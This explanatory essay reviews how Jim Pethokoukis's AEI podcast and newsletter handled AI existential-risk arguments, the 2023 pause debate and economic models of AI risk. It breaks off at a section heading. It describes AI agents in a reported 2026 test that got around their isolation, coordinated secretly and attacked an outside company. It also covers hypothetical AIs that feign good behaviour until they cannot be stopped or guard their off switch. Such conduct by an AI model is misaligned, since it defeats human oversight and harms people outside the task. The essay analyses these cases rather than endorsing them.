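# Jim Pethokoukis and his podcast "Political Economy" on AI existential risk and "doomer" arguments

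## The podcast, its host and its episodes on AI danger

James Pethokoukis is an American writer on economic policy. He is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a centre-right think tank in Washington, where he hosts the interview podcast "Political Economy". In recent years he has also joined the debate over whether advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. He is a sceptic who wants faster technological progress, and he has interviewed people on both sides.

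Before joining AEI, Pethokoukis was the Washington columnist for Reuters Breakingviews and the business editor of US News & World Report, according to his Brookings biography, *James Pethokoukis*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2024) introduced him on its podcast as a CNBC contributor, the author of *The Conservative Futurist* and the writer of the newsletter "Faster, Please!". He still writes for AEI. In *AI at the Ground-Level for Business*, dated 30 November 2026, Pethokoukis (2026) urged patience about how long established firms will need to put AI to good use.

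Pethokoukis's podcast and his newsletter are separate outlets. "Political Economy" is an AEI podcast that has run since 2012. Its page in Apple's podcast directory, AEI's *Political Economy with Jim Pethokoukis*, describes its guests as economists, business leaders and academics, and most conversations last between 20 and 40 minutes. Most of what Pethokoukis and his guests have said about AI catastrophe appeared in the newsletter's essays or in its own interview series, "Faster, Please!—The Podcast".

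### The vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Science Friday's *What Is AGI* quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind describing it in nearly the same terms. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

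A doomer is someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the word is often an insult. In his introduction to a newsletter interview with Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, Pethokoukis describes "AI doomers" who "proselytize their catastrophic message". He treats the loss of America's competitive edge as a much more real threat than a "supposed" existential risk. Thierer's employer, the R Street Institute, reposted the introduction as *My chat with tech policy analyst Adam Thierer on regulating AI*.

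Pethokoukis set out his own pair of labels in *The Conservative Futurist* (2023). Up Wing people welcome technological risk-taking for the sake of progress, and Down Wing people resist it. Both groups include people on the left and the right. When he discussed the book on a colleague's programme, AEI's *Hardly Working with Brent Orrell*, the notes presented "UpWing" policies on technology and growth as the way to an abundant future, through changes that many people find disorienting. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, similarly traces calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion, found across the political spectrum, to the risk and disruption of economic dynamism.

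That may well be right about many of the people who want a ban, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. The labels also don't easily fit someone who is Up Wing about nuclear power and gene editing but thinks superintelligence is a special case.

### How much of the programme concerns AI

Judging by episode titles, very little of Jim Pethokoukis's podcast is about AI. LanguaTalk, a language-learning site, lists 100 episodes of *Political Economy with Jim Pethokoukis* between April 2021 and November 2025. Four mention AI in the title: those with Melanie Mitchell (March 2022), Brent Orrell (April 2023), Bronwyn Howell (May 2024) and Hal Brands (November 2025). Together they last 114 minutes out of roughly 2,660, or about 4 per cent. Housing, tax, trade and the state of the economy get far more time. Titles are a crude guide, and AI may have come up in other episodes, such as one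 with the historian Chris Miller about computer chips.

The podcast also came out less often just as AI became a public concern. The list has 34 entries for the last eight months of 2021, 28 for 2022, 16 for 2023, 10 for 2024 and 12 for 2025. As of April 2026, the Brands episode was the most recent one listed.

A fifth relevant episode, with Toby Ord, is from 2020, so it falls outside the list. The full run is much longer than 100 episodes, since AEI counts the Brands episode as number 330.

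### The episodes that survive only as show notes

Ord's is the one episode about existential risk as such. Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had just published *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's long-term future. The notes to the episode, by Pethokoukis, in *Toby Ord*, start from nuclear weapons, which first gave humanity the power to wipe itself out, and name biotechnology and AI as technologies that enlarge this power. They give Ord's thesis as well: protecting the future from natural and man-made threats is the defining challenge of our time. No transcript accompanies them, and they do not record how much of the conversation went to AI or what the host made of the argument. (Ord gave Pethokoukis a second interview in 2025.)

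In *Melanie Mitchell*, Pethokoukis (2022) interviewed Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, about AI itself. He began by observing that optimists had been promising true AI for half a century. He asked whether to be sceptical of the excitement over deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, or whether a revolution was near. If it was, he asked, should people fear mass unemployment, or "even worse dystopian scenarios" out of science fiction? The notes for this episode also include the questions but not the answers.

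Pethokoukis does mention in them Mitchell's 2021 paper "Why AI is Harder Than We Think", which is about the fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. Mitchell explained the title on another podcast, The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Currents 036*). She used "AI" as the field's founders had in the 1950s, to mean a machine with human-level abilities, such as a capable housekeeping robot or an assistant that can answer any question.

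Some of her views from March 2022 are available in writing, because Pethokoukis asked her five short questions for the newsletter at about the same time. In Faster, Please!'s *Week in Review+ #3* she recalled that the programs of 1972 were "brittle", so a small change in the task could make them fail. When Pethokoukis asked what to learn from the million self-driving cars that were supposed to be on the road by 2020, she said that deployment among people is always harder than engineers imagine, because people do unpredictable things and a machine without common sense will run into situations it cannot handle. She thought a talking computer like the one in *Star Trek* might be possible, and much more likely than HAL, the murderous computer in *2001*.

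These claims concern the AI of early 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Since then the *Star Trek* computer has more or less become an everyday product, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Mitchell remains a sceptic, though for somewhat different reasons. In August 2026, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she argued that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She gave her views on existential risk in another programme, Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI*, whose host thought the arguments for the risk were sound and invited her as a prominent voice against them.

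In *Brent Orrell*, released on 14 April 2023, Pethokoukis asked Orrell, an AEI colleague who works on job training, how AI would affect the economy and how workers could prepare. Judging by its notes, the episode did not address catastrophe, though it came out about three weeks after an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

### Howell on regulating what nobody can foresee

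The last two episodes have transcripts. Bronwyn Howell, an AEI fellow who teaches at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, studies the regulation of new technologies. *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), her conversation with Pethokoukis, opens with the precautionary principle, the rule that society should hold back a new technology until someone has shown it to be safe. Howell's slightly looser version permits release within tight limits once tests show that any harm will stay below a set level. Pethokoukis suggested that governments had approached AI this way since ChatGPT appeared, and she agreed.

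She objects that applying the principle requires knowledge nobody has. The people at risk from a new medicine are those who take it, and trials give some idea of which doses are safe. AI systems develop capabilities that their developers did not plan, so regulators do not know which harms to guard against. They may block something useful, or build defences against a harm that was never going to happen. Product-safety law also assumes that the maker controls the product until it reaches the customer, but AI developers often build on open-source software that others wrote, and strangers then adapt the result. Howell thought, but did not explain in detail, that there might be a better model in the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources.

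Pethokoukis worried that a grand AI law might make everyone feel safe when they were not. Howell answered with the example of early motoring laws that required a man with a flag to walk ahead of each car. She said lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag instead of the car, so they were unprepared when the flag went away. She suspected that much of the activity on AI served as a "safety valve" for politicians under pressure to do something.

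Both thought existing arrangements could deal with much of the risk. Pethokoukis listed consumer protection, product recalls and negligence law. Howell added that developers have no interest in releasing harmful products and already test them. As evidence she cited a Stanford count of 123 incidents of harm from AI in 2023, a tiny fraction of all uses of it. The figure is weak support for so broad a point. It covers the systems of 2023, and a low rate of everyday harm is little guide to the chance of a rare and enormous one, which is what doomers fear.

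Pethokoukis also told Howell that he had heard others argue for early regulation as the pro-innovation policy. They expect that if governments leave the industry unregulated, something will go wrong, and the backlash will bring far harsher regulation than a few agreed rules would have. He replied that this assumes one knows what to regulate against, and Howell agreed. She pointed out that the European Union's AI Act concentrates on harms familiar from earlier technology, such as bias and deepfakes, and that heavy compliance costs would leave the field to the few firms rich enough to bear them.

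Pethokoukis gave no special weight to warnings from inside the AI companies, since the people giving them were speculating about machines that did not yet exist and were in no better position than anyone else. Howell thought engineers might be in a worse position, because they see the system and not how society will use it. That is in some tension with her reliance on the same engineers' tests and incentives to keep products safe. And if nobody can foresee what future systems will do, that counts against confident reassurance as much as confident alarm.

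Howell teaches decision-making under uncertainty, and her general advice was to wait for more information and keep remedies ready in case of disaster. This is sound when a society can recover from the disaster and learn from it. A society cannot, by definition, recover from an existential catastrophe, so the advice applies there only with a further argument that the catastrophe is very unlikely or that clear warning would come first. Neither speaker made such an argument, and human extinction did not come up in the conversation. Pethokoukis came closest when he described the view of people who would rather not regulate on the basis of "science fiction kinds of harms".

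### Brands on AI and the rivalry with China

It did come up eighteen months later, in an episode with Hal Brands, Pethokoukis's AEI colleague and a historian of American foreign policy. *Hal Brands* (Pethokoukis, 2025) is mostly about America's place in a changing world order. About halfway through, Pethokoukis asked how human-level AI might shift the balance of power, depending on who built it first.

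Brands said he was not competent to judge whether AGI was feasible, or "whether the robots are going to kill us all 10 years from now". But he said the countries that master an era's key technologies tend to set its rules. He distinguished the race to build AGI from the race to use AI throughout an economy and a military. He thought the United States was doing well in the first but was less sure about the second.

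Pethokoukis then asked whether the possibility of AGI deserved the same enormous intellectual effort from the Pentagon that governments devoted to nuclear war and escalation during the Cold War. This is the most direct question about AGI in any of the surviving transcripts.

Brands's answer was an emphatic yes for AI as an instrument of national power, including what China might do with it. If there was "even a modest possibility" that the bolder forecasts were right, he said, it would be negligent not to think about AI as hard as strategists once thought about nuclear weapons. He called scenarios in which humans lose control of AI "trickier", and said planners should take them seriously but not be "paralyzed" by them, because rivals will press ahead whatever America does. He added that many doomsday scenarios, those in which AGI brings runaway escalation and crises between states, rest on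 a faulty understanding of international politics and often on a misreading of the Cold War.

That last argument comes from his own field and deserves some weight, although he gave only its conclusion and called the rest a "rabbit hole". It applies to catastrophes caused by war between states. It does not cover an AI system escaping its makers' control when no government wanted a fight, which was the case he had declined to judge. His two answers also seem to set different standards. He thought a modest probability was enough to justify an all-out effort on the military uses of AI, but for loss of control, where the stakes are at least as high, he asked only that people take the matter seriously. Pethokoukis did not press him on the difference and next asked whether the American military could build enough drones.

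## The case that AI could end humanity, and his reply

Brands had declined to judge whether people might lose control of AI when no government wanted a fight, which is the scenario most doomers have in mind. Two guests presented it to Pethokoukis on the newsletter's podcast in 2025: James Miller, an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts, and Toby Ord, in his second interview.

### The argument from start to finish

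AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, and there is no known reason ability should stop at the human level. AI might pass that level quickly if it took over AI research. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought explained how in a November 2025 interview with Pethokoukis, which appears in Play Podcasts' *Faster, Please!*. By one estimate he cited, running a given AI system becomes 10 to 1,000 times cheaper within a year as algorithms improve. So if AI could do research better than any person, a company could run at least ten times as many artificial researchers on the same chips a year later, and they would find ways to make AI cheaper still.

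Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well in training, not by writing goals into it. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in a new situation. Nate Soares, a prominent doomer, makes this point in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) by calling such systems "grown" rather than "crafted". Testing is of limited help, because a system that has learned to care about people will look the same as one that has learned to please its examiners for as long as the examiners are watching.

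According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, many wrong goals would be dangerous because agents with very different final goals would all seek power, resources and their own survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea between 2008 and 2012. Another computer scientist, Stuart Russell, illustrates it with a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so if it plans well enough, it has a reason to stop people from reaching the switch, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival. Money and computing power are useful in the same way, whether the final goal is to cure cancer or to make paperclips.

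The last step is loss of control. A system that plans better than people and has conflicting goals would foresee their resistance, and might behave well until they could no longer stop it. The remedies that Howell wanted kept ready would then come too late. Even without hating anyone, the system could cause people to die by using the land, energy or materials they depend on for something else.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so small differences in confidence at each step make a large difference to the result. If each of the four steps has a 50 per cent chance, given the earlier ones, the overall probability is about 6 per cent. At 80 per cent a step it is 41 per cent, and at 97 per cent it is 89 per cent. Expert estimates vary at least as widely. In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, Pethokoukis (2025) quoted a summary by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner that puts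 the AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton at zero and about 50 per cent respectively, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100 per cent. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were at roughly 10 to 25 per cent. Growiec and Prettner call these numbers guesstimates, which seems right.

### Miller and the limits of markets

Pethokoukis introduced the Miller interview, released on 24 October 2025, by admitting that some readers thought he spent too little time on AI's downsides. Miller calls himself a "free-market AI doomer". He was more or less a socialist when young, but came to believe in markets after studying them. He then concluded that they were pushing the world towards a technology that would destroy it. He compared the change to losing one's religion.

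Markets can do this through what economists call a negative externality, a harm that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the smoke from a factory. The owners of a firm that builds a dangerous AI system would keep the profits but bear only a tiny share of the risk, since nearly all the people who might die are outsiders. They would therefore take risks that the rest of the world would never agree to. Competition makes this worse, because a firm that holds back may lose its place to one that does not.

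Miller doesn't fit the Down Wing label well, and not only because of his economics. In his essay *AI Is Going To Kill Us All—or Save Me*, he describes a stroke at 57 that left him with constant pain and the fear of another. He has a strong personal reason to want what AI might do for medicine.

Pethokoukis said that most economists in Washington and on Wall Street see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and asked Miller what they were missing. Miller conceded that most technologies have turned out fairly well and that anyone who goes by trends should not be a doomer. But he thought AI would break the pattern because people would not be in control of it. He compared earlier military inventions to a better rifle, and AI to having mercenaries run the entire army.

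Pethokoukis then asked why Miller was so confident that such a technology would arrive, leaving aside whether it would do harm. He stressed that he was no technologist and was wary of making predictions himself. Miller began his answer with the growth in AI's capabilities. He therefore trusts that trend to continue but doubts that societies will keep adapting to new machines as they have before. These views are consistent, but his reason for the second is the mercenary comparison, so his argument depends on it.

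He had also become gloomier. He compared humanity to passengers on a plane that nobody knows how to land, and said that after ChatGPT he expected less time in the air. The Chinese language models frightened him more, because any agreement to hold back would now have to include China.

### Ord's one in six

In an early 2025 interview, Ord and Pethokoukis discussed climate change, nuclear war and pandemics before turning to AI. According to the transcript in ivy.fm's *Podcasts about Toby Ord*, Pethokoukis asked whether the robots would kill us after taking our jobs. Ord was quite concerned. His book had put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, and he still thought that was about right, with most of the risk coming from AI.

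Ord acknowledged that his reasoning was abstract. If the chess champion Magnus Carlsen played him, Ord could not predict the moves, but he could predict that Carlsen would win. Similarly, he argued, if people build machines smarter than themselves and cannot control the machines' values, they should expect the machines to end up in charge. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who demands a detailed account of how AI would win, but it leaves open whether the world is enough like chess, where both players start with equal forces and skill decides nearly everything.

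Pethokoukis mostly asked questions here rather than arguing. The views he offered tended to support Ord's. He supposed that the rivalry between the United States and China made matters worse, and he suggested that a retreat from globalisation would push the risk above one in six. Ord agreed that it might. He pointed out that the United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so a government that counts only harm to Americans will undervalue preventing a global catastrophe by a factor of about 25. Ord was still optimistic about treaties.

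Ord also listed several things that had turned out better than he had feared. When he wrote his book, the leading systems were game-players that learned only how to beat an adversary, and he could not see how anyone would teach them ethics. Language models, he said, have been trained on more moral philosophy than he has read, and they judge behaviour fairly well. The remaining problem is getting them to care about ethics. They also reason in plain English before they answer, and overseers can inspect that reasoning.

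He did not expect a catastrophe within a couple of years, partly because the systems of the time could not carry out long plans. If a system has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, it finishes a ten-step task only about 35 per cent of the time. But this limit can weaken quickly as reliability improves. At 99 per cent a step, the system finishes a ten-step task about 90 per cent of the time and a hundred-step task about 37 per cent of the time.

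Much of that protection has gone. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that during 2025 AI agents, which act on a computer as well as answer questions, became able to automate software tasks that take hours. Ord's view of the models also changed. By June 2025, according to ivy.fm, he was discussing how the return of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, had made models more deceptive.

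### Yudkowsky and Soares

Ord gives humanity better than even odds, but Yudkowsky and Soares, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, are more pessimistic. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They do not claim to know when or how this would happen, but they think the outcome is predictable.

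Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection in effect trained humans to pass on their genes. Humans came to like sugar and sex, and once they had the technology, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to likewise produce a system with drives that happened to go with high scores. When the system has new options, they expect it to satisfy those drives in ways its makers never intended. They think people would survive in very few of the possible outcomes.

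In *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, Rutt and Soares discussed whether researchers could learn to look inside the networks in time. They also discussed an experiment in which researchers found the pattern inside a model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it to make the model bring up the bridge constantly. That is real progress, but it is a long way from finding and correcting whatever in a network amounts to its goals. Soares proposes a political remedy in which the United States, China and other countries join in stopping superintelligence. He argued for this in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast interview for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

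The comparison with evolution supports the claim that training will miss its target, but it is much weaker evidence that every miss is fatal. Evolution had no engineers who could examine the results and try again, and human values have stayed close enough to its "target" that most people still want children. One can see a serious danger here and still be far from certain of catastrophe, as Ord is. In July 2026 he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that AI research by AI would probably not set off an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He still favoured a moratorium on superintelligence because he found the opposite credible enough to justify one.

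Pethokoukis does not seem to have replied to Yudkowsky by name, or to the book, which his March 2025 essay predates by six months. Yudkowsky had called two years before the essay for a willingness to bomb rogue data centres, but the essay names him only in a list of estimates quoted from Growiec and Prettner. It objects to doomers in general, with an argument Pethokoukis borrowed from someone else.

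### "AI doesn't want"

In the essay, Pethokoukis responds to Growiec and Prettner's economic model of AI risk. He complains that their conclusions depend on assumptions nobody can prove, then offers what he calls a deeper critique. He writes that safety researchers too often treat AI as an autonomous agent with an instinct for self-preservation, which he calls "more science fiction than computer science". He credits the point to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and quotes him at length. Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He argues that AI did not evolve through a struggle to survive, that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will.

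In a 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z, Andreessen traces the fear of rebellious creations back through *Frankenstein* to the myth of Prometheus. He adds, fairly, that the doomers' arguments deserve an answer on their merits.

But the doomers' argument does not need AI to be alive or to feel anything. A chess program has no wish to win, yet it finds the moves that beat nearly every human player. When researchers say that a program has a goal, they usually mean just that it selects actions by how well they lead to some result. Instrumental convergence concerns goals in this sense, and a toaster is safe because it does not plan toward any. Andreessen is right that evolution gave animals a fear of death and gave computers nothing of the kind, but Russell's coffee robot guards its off switch without any such fear.

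Some routes to disaster require even less. Growiec and Prettner allow that people might willingly hand authority to AI for the sake of efficiency and competitive advantage. Pethokoukis lists five ways this could end badly, each with a scenario he had ChatGPT write. In one, AI runs the water, power and food systems for decades and then breaks down, and nobody remembers how to operate them. He raises his objection only a few paragraphs later, but it doesn't address this scenario, because the AI in it doesn't want anything.

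A better, empirical version of Andreessen's point is that trained systems may not pursue aims persistently, and that doomers may be reasoning about an idealised planner nobody has built. That was a reasonable description of chatbots in 2023, which answered a question and stopped. Ord gave it some support in 2025 when he counted it as good news that language models were "not inherently agents". But the claim is about particular systems and may not hold for later ones.

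### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a test of their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had been communicating on a message board nobody had authorised. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

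Yudkowsky and colleagues give a longer and more dramatic account. They say agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and that successive groups of them debated, chose leaders and worked together to get resources and internet access. Andreessen would object to that vocabulary, but the plainer facts in METR's report are enough to damage his argument. Software that wants nothing, in his sense, went well beyond its task, got around its restrictions and attacked an outside company because doing so served an end. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts.

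The incident is still very far from extinction. The agents were after information about a test, which is a small aim, and by Yudkowsky and colleagues' own account, each group was wiped out before the next began. To end humanity, an AI system would have to hold out against people who were trying hard to stop it, and it would need some means of killing them. The incident provides no evidence that any system can do either. Jerry Kaplan, an AI veteran and a sceptic, discussed the rogue agents that October with Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, and still held that the doomers were mistaken.

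### Giving AI something to lose

If AI systems do come to pursue goals of their own, one response is to make peace more rewarding than conflict. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher whom Pethokoukis interviewed for the newsletter's podcast in February 2025, and the legal scholar Peter Salib proposed this in a 2024 paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that by default people and a capable AI with different goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to people and the second is the payoff to the AI. The numbers are only illustrative.

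| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack (shut it down)** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI expects people to leave it alone, it gets 3 for peace and 5 for attacking. If it expects them to attack, it gets 0 for peace and 1 for attacking. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for people, so both sides attack and get 1 when they could have had 3.

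Goldstein and Salib would change the payoffs by giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI that can keep what it earns has a reason to trade, and it would lose every future bargain by going to war. If trade adds 3 to each side's payoff from peace, that payoff rises to 6, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. Each side then does best to keep the peace if it expects the other to do so. A side that expects an attack still prefers to strike, so rights could make cooperation stable once there was some trust but would not create that trust.

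The proposal assumes that an AI's behaviour can follow goals and respond to incentives, which Andreessen denies. Like the doomers' argument, it needs no assumption about feelings. Its weak point is the number 6, which depends on people continuing to offer something the AI could not get more easily by taking it. That becomes harder the further AI pulls ahead of them. Property rights would also let AI systems grow rich legally, which might help cause the loss of control that the rights were meant to prevent.

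## Whether stopping AI is riskier than continuing

Goldstein and Salib's proposal is meant for a world that already has powerful AI. Many doomers would rather nobody built it until someone knows how to control it. In late March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Pethokoukis responded within days in his newsletter with an essay called *No to the AI Pause*.

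### The six-month pause

Pethokoukis opens the essay by wondering how the pandemic would have gone if researchers had paused work on mRNA vaccines in the late 2010s, and whether a pause in atomic research in the 1930s would have kept the Pacific war going into 1946. These examples are a useful reminder that delay harms people, even if nobody can identify them. But he chose them with hindsight. Nobody thought mRNA research might wipe out humanity, and the atomic bomb is an awkward example of a technology to hurry, since it is the first man-made existential risk in his own notes for Ord's 2020 episode.

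Pethokoukis also put geopolitics at the centre of his case. He quoted Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who expects the first country with AGI to gain an advantage like America's brief nuclear superiority in the late 1940s. Daniel Castro of ITIF, whom Pethokoukis interviewed in the same issue, said that China would not stop under any scenario. Pethokoukis said he would have problems with the pause even if it were workable across countries.

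Those problems stemmed from the precautionary principle. He feared that the principle was built into the pause and would one day lead people to demand a permanent one, well before AGI. That would deprive humanity of a powerful tool for flourishing. He ended with Captain Kirk of *Star Trek* telling his officers that risk is their business. Kirk's crew had volunteered, though, and Miller complains that most of the people AI companies put at risk have not.

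The companies did not pause, so nobody found out whether six months would have become much longer, though it could have. One reader of the essay cited as a precedent the pause in American student-loan repayments, which lasted more than three years. But people who wanted an indefinite halt, such as Yudkowsky, were already asking for one openly.

A week later AEI published *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), a reply to the letter. Pethokoukis did not write it, though a reader might easily think he did. The copy on the R Street Institute's website lists the authors as Brent Orrell (Pethokoukis's podcast guest that month), Adam Thierer, and Chris Meserole of Brookings. They also answered Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on rogue data centres, though they called him only a "prominent AI ethicist". They thought a pause would delay better detection of strokes and cancers, as well as cheaper clean energy.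 They put much of their trust in existing law, as Pethokoukis did a year later with Howell, and wanted new rules added as actual problems arose.

When discussing China, they recalled that the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and then rushed to develop them. That is a fair reason to be wary of agreements nobody can verify. It is weaker evidence that a country loses by keeping its word, since the secret programme did not win the Soviet Union the Cold War.

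### Why growth might make the world safer

By January 2025 Pethokoukis had a more formal argument. In Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* he concluded that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". He relied on *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), which economist Philip Trammell and former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner had released the month before. Aschenbrenner expects AGI by the late 2020s.

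Their model starts from the hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is constant, the chance of surviving a period is exp(−hazard × years). As an illustration, suppose humanity has to get through a dangerous stage of technology. At a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year for 100 years, the cumulative risk is 18.1 per cent. If faster progress shortens the stage to 30 years and doubles the hazard to 0.4 per cent, the risk falls to 11.3 per cent. But if it raises the hazard to 0.8 per cent, the risk is 21.3 per cent, higher than on the slower route. In this example, speed reduces the cumulative risk only if the faster route's hazard is below about 0.67 per cent a year, or three and a third times the slower route's.

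This is the first of the two channels in Pethokoukis's essay: faster progress means less time on each dangerous rung of the ladder. The second is that richer societies pay more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate as

hazard = k × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy, and k is a constant. People give up the remaining share for safety, through spending or through bans on risky processes. In their main simulation α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard if nothing else changes, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. So a society that doubles its technology and spends the whole gain on safety keeps its old standard of living and halves its hazard.

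In the model, an ideal planner at first gives up no consumption for safety, because a poor society has better uses for its money, and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up more and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve economists draw for pollution.

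In the simulation, the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a six-month halt to all technology would lower it by about 0.03 points. A permanent halt makes catastrophe eventually certain, because the hazard never falls. In this model, the case against the 2023 pause therefore depends almost entirely on Pethokoukis's fear that it would become permanent.

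### From technology in general to AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies when everything that affects the hazard speeds up evenly, vaccines as well as pathogens. They warn that it may not hold if people speed up one technology alone, and they give an example in which this cuts the chance of survival from positive to zero. Pethokoukis applies the result to AI in particular. He might answer that AI speeds up every other field, but for the result to hold, AI would have to speed up safety about as much as danger, and their model does not show that it would.

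They also assume in their main model that danger comes from having a technology. If it comes from developing one, as it would if the main risk were that the first superintelligence escapes control, the effect of speed is ambiguous, because facing a one-time risk sooner does not reduce it. In that version of the model, stopping altogether is the safest course. The doomers' case is mostly about this kind of risk.

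The wealth channel also depends on governments responding well. In the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Rivalry between companies raises a similar problem. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but can raise or lower the risk of doom.

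Pethokoukis contrasted a broad slowdown with targeted regulation, and he passed on Aschenbrenner's proposals for tighter security at AI labs and a non-proliferation regime. He also reported Aschenbrenner's warning that an international race through an intelligence explosion would be extremely risky, a warning that is hard to reconcile with the essay's conclusion. The long passage he quotes from the paper ends with a sentence about managing risks "rather than trying to slow down progress". The rest of the passage comes from the paper's introduction, but that sentence does not appear there and may be his own gloss.

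Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more careful, saying their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing severe regulation sooner. They add that if Andreessen, whose views Pethokoukis borrowed elsewhere, means that society should never give up much consumption for safety, their paper does not support him. In a December 2025 revision, they describe a rate of technological growth that minimises risk, which they think is typically positive and "may easily be high". If there is such a rate, growing faster than it would increase risk.

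### How much risk the benefits would justify

Pethokoukis acknowledged in the same essay that Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reached a more cautious result. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what one-time chance of extinction a society should accept for AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of income is worth as much as the last. At 2 or 3, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, and even infinite wealth adds little for people who are already comfortable.

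The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in Jones's model. In the last column, AI also halves the yearly death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones thinks values above 1 are more plausible, partly because at 1 or below a society would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Longer lives change the result so much because their benefit and the harm of extinction are both measured in years of life. A person who dies of cancer loses their remaining years, just as a person who dies in an AI catastrophe does.

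This is probably the best argument for continuing with AI in anything Pethokoukis cites, though he gives it only a few lines in parentheses. Miller, who hopes AI might repair the effects of his stroke, would see its appeal. The argument has two large gaps, both of which Jones admits. The model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though many people think the chance of extinction is much worse. It also leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower. Society could still gain the longer lives after waiting, but people who died in the meantime would miss them.

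Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are far stricter. With risk aversion of 2, a discount rate of 3 per cent and AI that raises growth to 30 per cent a year, they find that a planner acting for everyone should accept at most about a one in 100,000 chance of immediate extinction. With a more permissive risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The figure rises to 93.9 per cent if there is a further 10 per cent chance of extinction 50 years later.

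### His answer to Growiec and Prettner

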